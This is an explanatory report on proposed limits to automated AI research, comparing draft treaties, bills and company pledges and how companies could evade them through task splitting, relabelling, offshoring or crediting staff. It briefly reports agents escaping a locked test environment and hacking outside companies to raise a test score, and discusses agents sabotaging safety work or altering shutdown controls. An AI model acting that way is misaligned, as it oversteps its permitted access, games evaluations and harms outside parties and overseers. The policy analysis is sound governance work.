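# How bans on automated AI research could be evaded through task splitting and general-purpose agents

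## AI research, its automation and four ways a ban could miss it

In automated AI research, AI systems rather than people do most of the work of improving AI systems. Some of this already happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, though people there still chose most of the goals. Some legislators, campaigners and AI company employees want governments to be able to limit the practice. Their proposals include bans, compute caps (limits on how much computing power a company may use to improve its models) and waiting periods during which a new model may not help build the next one. A company could comply with the wording of any of these rules while the research continued.

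### Models, training and inference

An AI model today consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on huge quantities of text or practice problems, measures how far the outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both use compute, which is computing work measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. A frontier model is the most capable model of its time, or close to it.

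A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. Access to tools turns an ordinary model into such an agent by letting it edit files, start programs, read error messages and try again.

Developers use inference for research as well as for serving customers, so the split between training and inference is a poor guide to which computing is research. To make training data, for example, a model writes thousands of solutions, a checker grades them, and the next model learns from the good ones. The chips also run inference when a coding agent works on a research problem.

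### What AI researchers do

A typical AI research project starts with an idea, perhaps a way for a model to relate the words of a long text to each other with less computation. Someone writes the code, prepares the data and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. Usually something breaks, and finding the fault takes a while. If the change helps, the team tries it at a larger size, and it may become part of the training run for the company's next main model. Engineers then have to watch that run for faults.

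AI researchers spend surprisingly little of their time on ideas. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits to describe their work. All eight said that coding and debugging were important and slow, and this work remained a core part of the job for senior people. One had spent at least a month programming variants of a single technique. The interviews predate the capable coding agents of 2026, so they describe how researchers divided their time when people did nearly all the work. They also help explain why automation has gone so far so quickly, since agents turned out to be good at coding and debugging, the slow part of the job.

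Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which economists use to track automation. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks as broad as analyzing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an engineer does, so Epoch AI compiled more than sixty narrower tasks. These fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

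Epoch AI's "Run" category covers the monitoring of training runs, the upkeep of computing clusters and the engineering that keeps the public service stable for customers. A list of AI research tasks that wasn't written for legal use thus includes work that most lawmakers would want to leave alone. Epoch AI also considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear in several stages. This overlap would also be a problem for a statute that covered only one stage. Epoch AI concedes that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

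Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental. Inventions on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its field as ready for automation, but Owen's interviewees described much the same routine two years earlier. One of them cautioned, however, that some training methods work only at very large scale, so the research can't consist entirely of small experiments.

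### Why making AI cheaper also makes it more capable

Capabilities research means research that makes AI models more able, or that makes the same ability cheaper to reach. The second half of that definition may look like bookkeeping. A little arithmetic shows why it belongs there. Forecasters often speak of "effective compute", which in its simplest form is

effective compute = C × a

where C is the number of operations a computer actually performs in training and a is how much the training method gets out of each operation, compared with some older method. Suppose a team finds a method that reaches the same test scores with half the operations, so that a doubles. The company can keep the ability fixed and save half the money. Or it can spend the old budget and get a model that would previously have cost twice as much. Nothing in the discovery itself settles which of the two will happen.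 (The formula is a simplification, since a method's benefit can change with the size of the model.)

Faster software raises the other term, C, for a given budget because the same chips do more useful operations per hour. Cheaper inference also feeds back into research, because a company can assign twice as many agents to it if each costs half as much to run.

These efficiency gains matter most when compute is scarce, and researchers expect it to be. For *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a person, a 900-fold increase in thinking. The interviewers concluded that compute for experiments would probably still hold back progress. Anything that reduces the compute that experiments need eases that constraint, so a ban that did not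 cover efficiency work would miss a large part of what it was meant to stop.

### The case for limits and the case against

The best-known call for limits is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. The version with 1,171 signatures includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier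 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The concern behind the letter is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build their successors. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two dangers. The first is the loss of oversight, since people may fail to notice accidents, or an agent that sabotages safety work, when agents do most of the research. The second is speed, since governments and safety engineers may not keep up with what new models can do. The distinction matters for the design of a ban because a rule that keeps people in charge of each decision protects oversight but may do little to slow research, and a compute cap slows research without improving supervision of the agents.

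On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better test score (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he wants the industry to slow its capability gains because of that incident and because progress became drastically faster from about that summer. He states that pacing does not mean halting training.

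The think tank IFP examined the letter's claims and found good evidence that AI is taking over more and more of the research, but weaker evidence that this speeds up progress overall. In August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no change. IFP also objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover almost any policy, and that slower progress would mean lost economic growth and delayed medical treatments. It still recommends 23 preparatory measures that it considers worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small.

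Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the risks from them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours regulation, makes a related point about timing in *How to pace the US frontier*. It argues that holding research to a constant share of compute would gain most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability, whereas the group thinks time is most useful later.

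The objection most relevant to evasion concerns who would comply. Anthropic supports having the option of a slowdown but warns that one that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, considers China unlikely to join a global pause and such a pause unachievable without it. Supporters of limits therefore have at least as much reason as opponents to care about loopholes, because a rule that is easy to evade restrains the companies that take it seriously and has little effect on the rest.

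### The four parts of a prohibition

A prohibition usually specifies an act, a subject or purpose, an actor and a place. An invented example is "No AI system may carry out, in the territory of a member state, research to make AI models more capable." The act is carrying out research, the subject is more capable models, the actor is an AI system, and the place is the territory of the member states. A ban could miss work that falls outside any one of these parts.

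A ban could miss the prohibited act through task splitting, which means dividing a prohibited project into parts that are each permitted when judged alone. None of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks is a research project by itself. For example, watching a run for faults is maintenance, and tabulating test scores is clerical work. If an inspector judges each job separately, a company's agents could do all of them and never "carry out research". The obvious fix is to judge the jobs together, but somebody then has to decide which ones belong together when thousands run at once and share code.

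The subject of a ban on automated AI research is hard to define because the same work can serve other purposes. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and repeats. It could do the same for a weather simulation. Apart from the code's purpose, this is ordinary performance engineering, which software companies everywhere pay for. Defining the subject by purpose requires proof of what people intended, while defining it by content risks covering much of the software industry.

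**The actor.** In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues observe that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Both "research under human direction" and "research done by AI" could be truthful descriptions of this project. Human approval can also become less thorough without anyone planning it. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck because agents produce so much.

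A company could evade a ban by moving its experiments to a non-party, a state that has not joined the agreement and is not bound by it. The company would then not need to relabel anything or present agents' work as people's. Whether this works depends largely on whether the rule is tied to the location of the chips, the engineers or the company's headquarters, which may be in three different countries.

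Closing one gap in a rule tends to create problems in another part of it. The AI Futures Project, for example, would avoid much of the argument over what counts as capabilities research by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve outside customers. But the group notes that a customer could use that service to generate training data and send it back to the company. The dispute would then be over who counts as an outside customer.

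### Evasion, avoidance and honest uncertainty

People who discuss loopholes often conflate three kinds of conduct that call for different responses. Suppose a law bans AI-run capabilities research but has a carve-out, or explicit exemption, for serving customers. A company's agents then find a way to cut the cost of running its model by a third.

If managers ordered the work for the next training run and recorded it as customer service, they committed deliberate evasion by breaking the law and falsifying the record. If the company's lawyers studied the carve-out and the company openly moved its efficiency team into the customer division, knowing that the training team would later pick up the code, it engaged in avoidance. Avoidance is lawful unless the statute has an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids arranging one's conduct to get around the rule. There is honest uncertainty if the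 engineers only wanted a cheaper service and nobody can tell whether the law covers the work once research agents start to benefit from the savings.

The code could be identical in cases of evasion, avoidance and uncertainty. Audits and penalties address evasion but not avoidance, which requires better drafting of the ban. Uncertainty about what the ban covers calls for guidance or an official who can rule on a case in advance. Punishing uncertainty as evasion would mostly lead engineers to keep fewer written records.

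Uncertainty may well be the most common of the three. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and regulators to struggle to separate them, both because companies know more about their own projects and because the line is blurred. Even an honest company would face these questions every week.

### No ban in force, and the evidence that remains

No binding ban on automated AI research was known to be in force anywhere in early December 2026, but there were bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes proposals in the United States and the United Kingdom. MeriTalk reported that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one on September 3 that would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. Later that month, Representative Ro Khanna was planning another aimed specifically at self-improving AI, according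 to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A further House bill, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents as a direct response to the July letter, would have a federal centre track self-improvement without forbidding it. In California, a state senator introduced a bill on December 7 with compute limits and a delay before new models may do AI research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). Legislators will take it up in 2027.

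Nobody has observed a ban on automated AI research either working or being violated. The evidence on evasion is all indirect, and its sources vary greatly in strength.

Draft treaties and bills are the easiest to check, because a reader can see whether the text covers efficiency work or mentions experiments abroad. But drafts change, and a court or agency may interpret the finished law more broadly than its critics expected. Some researchers also test definitions on borderline cases. A definition is unclear if careful people classify the same project differently. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a company with billions at stake would choose how to describe its projects, while the people in the test had no such choice.

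Precedents from other fields are the only source on how firms and governments have behaved under actual prohibitions with money at stake, but their lessons are hard to apply to AI. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose, so a method that worked for weapons inspectors may not work for AI.

Experiments can show that an AI agent can do a particular task, but they are much weaker evidence about a whole research programme. Anthropic warns against treating its code-speed test result as a real-world training speedup, and the result of its April safety project did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Company records are closest to actual practice, but companies choose what to publish and the measures are often crude. For example, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter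 of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Mathematical models can estimate effects that no one has yet been able to observe, such as how far a compute cap would slow progress if some of the permitted work also advanced capabilities, but the estimates depend on inputs that nobody has measured. When the AI Futures Project modelled its own proposal, it assumed that compute set aside for safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of the company's compute would. A company skilled at relabelling capabilities work as safety research might push that figure much higher.

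## What the draft treaties, bills and company pledges forbid

The most detailed text on restricting AI research is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its draft covers research by people as well as by AI systems, so a company could not avoid the restrictions by crediting its AI agents' work to its staff. The American bills mostly target AI systems, while Anthropic's waiting period, adopted in November 2026, limits what the company does with its newest model, so each approach leaves different work unrestricted.

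### The treaty's restricted research

Article VIII of the draft treaty sets out five categories of Restricted Research. One category, which covers much of what AI companies do, is improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or make the development, deployment or use of AI more efficient. The others are training methods that work across scattered sites or on consumer hardware, research into AI other than machine learning, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs.

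The treaty would create an agency, ISIA, whose Research Controls division would sort all Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Governments could allow Controlled Research but would have to monitor it and let the division review it. They could not carry out Banned Research, would have to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so, and could not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The treaty doesn't itself put any project in the Banned class, so whether it would stop automated AI research depends on the division's decisions. If the division classed coding agents' experiments as Controlled, they could continue under monitoring.

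The drafters chose to let the division revise the categories as conditions change. The division must also answer researchers who ask where a boundary lies, which would help an honest company that doesn't know whether its work is legal. A fixed list of methods from 2016 would now be out of date. According to a note to the article, AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from that year, does not fit neatly into the way developers now build models.

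Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why MIRI would restrict research as well as the size of training runs. A limit on size alone would lose its effect as algorithms improved. The other categories of restricted research protect enforcement, because inspectors can find a few large clusters of specialized chips but would struggle if developers learned to train frontier models on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues also wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research. They conceded in November 2025 that later advances could weaken their plan. A treaty signed now would have to deal with agents that already write most of the code at a leading company.

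Article VIII applies regardless of who does the research. If a company's agents find a better training method and an engineer puts her name on it, the method is still Restricted Research. So is the work of a graduate student who tests the same method by hand, and if the division bans that line of work, her university may not be able to teach it. The article's notes cite *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine's plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. An American ban on publishing algorithms would probably face the same challenge.

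### What counts as a method

*Article II* defines the methods in question as "the broad set of methods used in AI development". Its examples include model architectures, data curation, data generation, training algorithms and ways of spreading work over many chips. It excludes methods that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as prompting (wording a request to a model well).

The exclusion is presumably meant to protect ordinary users. But a company can make a coding agent much better at research without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or by organizing hundreds of copies into teams. Read literally, the treaty allows this work.

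Inference software is harder to classify. Suppose an agent makes a company's model a third cheaper to run. Article VIII covers efficiency in "deployment, or use", which suggests that the drafters wanted to include such savings. Yet it covers them only when they come from improvements to the methods for creating models, and faster inference doesn't change any weights, so the new code could be exempt. If the company then uses the cheaper inference to write training data for its next model, the same code could become restricted, because data generation is on the list of methods. The drafters could fix this by confining the exclusion to prompting and naming inference software in the definition, but that would also restrict a great deal of commercial engineering.

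Article II does not define "frontier model", but this matters less than it seems to. The definition of methods covers AI development in general, so a company could hardly avoid the definition by claiming that its new algorithm was only for small models.

Overreach may be the more serious problem. Article VIII asks governments to judge research by its likely effect, so they don't need to prove intent. Scher and colleagues describe the research restrictions as narrowly targeted, but the wording could cover work on a faster weather simulation if the same technique also sped up AI training. The Research Controls division would have to narrow the wording, and a company could then describe its work to fit whatever the division allowed.

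### Small experiments and the compute limits

Article IV of the treaty also prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run (further training after a model's initial training on large datasets) above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over the training code. They may proceed if ISIA does not respond within 30 days, although ISIA can extend its review. Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither a report nor approval.

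Scher and colleagues call the limits conservative, since nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum.

Article IV applies to each run separately, which leaves room for task splitting. A hundred runs just below 10²² FLOP add up to about 10²⁴, the size of the largest run the treaty permits, and none of them needs a report. Article II's definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings, so a company couldn't present such a search as dozens of unrelated runs. But the definition doesn't combine separate experiments on different ideas. Article IV also doesn't add together several rounds of post-training on one model, although ISIA would see the larger rounds. Counting cumulative compute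 for each model, and for each developer over a year, would narrow both gaps.

The limits on hardware give a rough idea of how much research could go unseen. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster at that limit performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at its rated speed. At half that speed, a realistic rate for training, it would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP:

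10²² ÷ (0.5 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 14 to 15 days

One such cluster, whose chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, could therefore complete about 25 unreported runs of the maximum size in a year, or thousands of smaller ones. The drafters accept this, and a note to Article II describes the hardware limit as twice the one that MIRI's leaders had called clearly safe, but likely still safe for some time. The small experiments would still be illegal if they were Banned Research under Article VIII, but chip monitoring would do little to reveal them.

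The drafters anticipated evasion quite carefully elsewhere. Developers can save compute by using numbers with fewer digits, so Article II counts operations by whichever of two methods gives the higher total. It treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings. It also presumes that unauthorized development above Article IV's limits aims at superintelligence, so prosecutors do not have to prove motive. No such presumption applies to research under Article VIII.

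Article IV also allows two thirds of ISIA's Executive Council to exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for runs above the limit. Exemptions by purpose would give a company a reason to relabel its work.

### Where the treaty applies

A member government must prevent Banned Research "by any entity within its jurisdiction". That plainly covers a foreign company's laboratory on its soil. It is less clear whether it covers a domestic company's subsidiary in a non-party, since states differ in how far they apply their laws to such subsidiaries. The ban on funding and hosting does not settle this, because it is addressed to governments ("No Party shall assist") and leaves open what a private company may fund overseas. A simple fix would be to add a sentence requiring each government to bind its own companies and citizens wherever they work.

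MIRI's main answer to offshore research is to bring every state into the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without wider enforcement would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The researchers expect a coalition led by the two countries to bring in nearly every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions where that fails. This could work, but it relies on diplomacy, and the agreement's wording would do little about a state that refused to join.

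### A ban on what systems can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, targets the abilities of AI systems. Sanders's office announced it on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

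In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define the target to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower bar than the one in news reports, which described the target as AI that exceeds human cognition. Including easily modified systems helps prevent evasion, because a company couldn't escape the ban by switching off an ability that it could switch back on.

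The most important provision for automated AI research covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen quotes the bill as introduced, now numbered S. 5493. It defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first being "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including deploying it inside a company.

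A ban based on what a system can do handles task splitting fairly well. The company breaks the law by having a system that could do a research project, so an inspector doesn't have to decide whether 1,000 small jobs add up to one. The company also can't evade the ban by crediting a person with the result.

It is hard to decide which systems have the capacity. Schlangen notes that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw what frontier companies already sell. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

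A company's lawyers would read "automate" more narrowly, arguing that it means automating the whole process and that people at their company still choose the goals. Under that reading, a company could stay legal by leaving one step to its staff, and task splitting would work again. The sponsors' reading makes a general coding agent illegal even when it only maintains a shop's website. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so the term doesn't settle which reading is correct. A court might well prefer the narrow one because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

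Those penalties extend to attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, and companies that try would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. This clause would help most against obvious shams, though its force would depend on how courts read such clauses. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties also cover reckless conduct. Covering recklessness makes the bill harsher, but it also means that a company could not safely plead ignorance if it declined to test its model because it suspected the model could automate research.

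The bill's ban on funding might apply to an American company that paid for a forbidden system in another country. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress makes clear otherwise, so it would be better for the drafters to state this explicitly. For foreign developers, the bill relies on international agreements and export controls.

Sanders defends the bill's breadth by arguing that an industry whose leaders admit they are losing control shouldn't build more advanced systems. Roll Call reports that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. He answered objections to a mandatory pause without an international deal by saying that no other industry sets its own rules according to its tolerance for risk.

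Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks could win some Republican support. That bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill leaves undefined.

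### Khanna's bill and California's cap

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is closer to a direct ban on self-improvement, but its exact wording was not public when he announced it. Khanna had given CNBC a summary, and both Stan and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the bill as forthcoming on September 29. According to Stan, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that independently change their objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

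A ban on models that improve themselves may not cover today's coding agents. These mostly help to build a successor, which is a different model with different weights, and people usually approve the important steps. A company could argue that its staff improved the next model with the help of software. The word "recursively" might also exclude a model that speeds up one training run, since it has not yet completed a loop. A definition would have to settle whether building a successor counts, and how much human involvement takes the work outside the ban.

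The bill's new agency would license the training of models as well as their release, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier company. A company whose research evaded the ban on self-improvement would still need a licence to train the model that used the results. The bill's summary also includes controls on advanced chips and a request that the administration seek enforceable agreements with China and other countries. Khanna told CNBC that he had based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

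Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta and state Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7. The bill would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and the companies would file monthly safety reports for independent verification. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

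Under a cap, a company can gain a lot by labelling parts of a project as something else, but splitting the project doesn't help if every part counts towards the total. If the cap is a share of the company's compute, a company that doubles its total compute can also double its self-improvement work without breaking the rule. The office could correct for this through quarterly adjustments if it acted quickly. The cap would not cover experiments abroad unless the total included the company's chips everywhere.

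### Waiting periods

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a framework for legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei uses a delay because self-improvement comes in degrees. In a passage quoted at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he describes a range from "mundane and unremarkable" uses, such as having a model write code to filter data, to a model that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He would draw the line between them by time. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be "used to enhance the capabilities of future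 frontier AI models". A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

"Significantly greater" needs a point of comparison. If it means greater than the best model anywhere, a company in second place would never have to wait. If it means greater than the company's own last model, a company could finish four modest updates instead of one big one without triggering the rule. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period would fix this, if everyone agreed on how to measure capability.

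"Used to enhance" is harder to define. It clearly covers a new model that designs training methods for its successor. But Amodei's examples of mundane work include making the mathematical operations on a company's chips more efficient, which makes the next model cheaper to train. Read literally, the rule would forbid using the new model for this, although Amodei's point was that such work is harmless. Timing is also a problem if the new model serves customers during the wait and the company trains on the conversations afterwards, because the use falls inside the period and the enhancement outside it. A researcher might also talk through an experiment with the new model, then write it up as her own. The wording seems to cover her, but the record would show only human work.

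Older models could continue doing research throughout, so the rule delays only the newest model's contribution.

Anthropic's voluntary version is shorter and worded differently. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". This is broader in one respect, since it covers future models of every kind. But "aimed at" makes the restriction depend on purpose, so an engineer trying to make customer service cheaper could use the new model even if the work also benefits the next training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that safety and security work may also continue, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14 days start after training, so it is unclear whether the company may use an unfinished version for research before then. A rule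 that covered every version from its first internal use would resolve this.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, harshly criticizes the delay. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, so the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also generously assumes that nothing useful happens during each wait, though staff and older models could prepare the new model's first assignments.

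The pledge applies to Anthropic wherever it works, so the company could not avoid it by moving work to an overseas office. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and like any national law, it would need other governments' help to bind foreign companies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, contains a threshold based on the speed of progress rather than the type of activity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company meets it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. A company can't evade such a threshold by renaming its projects. But a company meets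 it only after research has accelerated, and people can dispute both the speed and the cause. The threshold also isn't a prohibition, although a legislature could attach one to it.

### The Beijing statement and the EU exemption

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024 with several "red lines" for AI. One forbids AI systems from improving themselves without human approval and assistance. It also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which a ban limited to self-improvement would miss.

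However, the line permits anything that a person approves and assists, and it sets no minimum for how much approval or assistance is needed. One manager could approve a year of experiments in an afternoon. Requiring assistance too is stricter than requiring only approval, but an engineer who restarts a failed run meets that requirement. The wording also fits a finished new model better than the thousands of small improvements that lead up to one. The scientists were stating a principle for governments to build on, and their statement is not binding. A statute that borrowed its language would need to specify what the approver must know and decide.

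The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it does not ban automated AI research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company puts them on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It separately excludes systems and models that serve only scientific research and development. According to the Act's preamble, legislators made these exclusions to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

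The sole-purpose exclusion would not cover a coding agent that a company also sells to customers, but the pre-market exclusion could cover the development of that agent's successor. Excluding pre-market work is sensible in product regulation, where most of the harm comes after release. In a ban on automated AI research, it would exempt the work the ban is meant to prevent, because companies use new models internally before they sell them.

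### The texts compared

The table shows whether each text's wording covers each of the four routes. "Yes" means the wording covers the conduct, whether or not an inspector would find it.

| Text | Task splitting | Ordinary optimization by general agents | Experiments in non-parties | Crediting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Partly. Article VIII covers small experiments that improve methods, but Article IV counts each run alone. | Mostly. Effect matters, not purpose, but agent tools and inference software may fall outside. | Unclear. The text does not expressly mention companies' foreign subsidiaries. | Yes. The same rule covers human research. |
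| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if "automate" includes parts of the process. On a narrow reading, one human step may defeat it. | Yes on the sponsors' reading, which also covers agents in everyday commercial use. | Partly. The ban on funding may reach foreign projects. | Yes. A system's capacity does not depend on who gets the credit. |
| Human Control Over AI Act (summary) | Unclear. The summary does not define a self-improvement loop, though training needs a licence. | Doubtful. An agent that speeds up code may not be improving itself. | Mostly no. The bill relies on agreements and export controls. | Doubtful. A company could say that its staff made the improvement. |
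| California's compute cap (summary) | Yes, if every part counts towards the total. | Depends on which work counts as self-improvement. | Only if the total includes chips abroad. | Depends on whether human-led projects count. |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | Partly. It covers each use of the new model, but small updates may not trigger a wait. | Probably, since faster code enhances later models, though Amodei calls such work mundane. | No for foreign companies, unless their governments adopt the rule. | Yes. Using the new model breaks the rule whoever signs the result. |
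| Anthropic's 14 days | Partly. Each part must have capabilities research as its aim. | No, if the aim is a cheaper service. | Yes for Anthropic, no for anyone else. | Yes. The pledge restricts use of the model, not authorship. |
| Beijing statement | Doubtful. It concerns improved or new systems, not the steps towards them. | Doubtful, for the same reason. | Yes in principle, but it binds no state. | No. Human approval and assistance make the work acceptable. |
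| EU AI Act | No. It does not prohibit the research. | No. Pre-market development is exempt. | No. It does not prohibit the research anywhere. | No. Authorship makes no difference to the exemption. |

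## Attempts to define capabilities work so that relabelling fails

Most texts that would limit AI research leave a future agency or the courts to define their central term. In November 2026 two pairs of researchers each wrote a definition, and both pairs expected companies to redescribe their projects to evade it. Each definition would separate the compute a company uses for capabilities work, which would be capped, from the rest of its compute.

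### Why measuring models is not enough

Earlier rules avoided the problem by measuring how much compute went into training a model. A 2023 American executive order used a compute threshold to decide which developers would have to report to the government. Training compute is hard to relabel, but a developer can often get a more capable model without crossing the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses several ways this could happen. A developer could fine-tune a finished model (train it further), use one model to train another, or expand a trained model instead of starting afresh. It could also use more compute for inference, since a model that works longer on each problem often does better.

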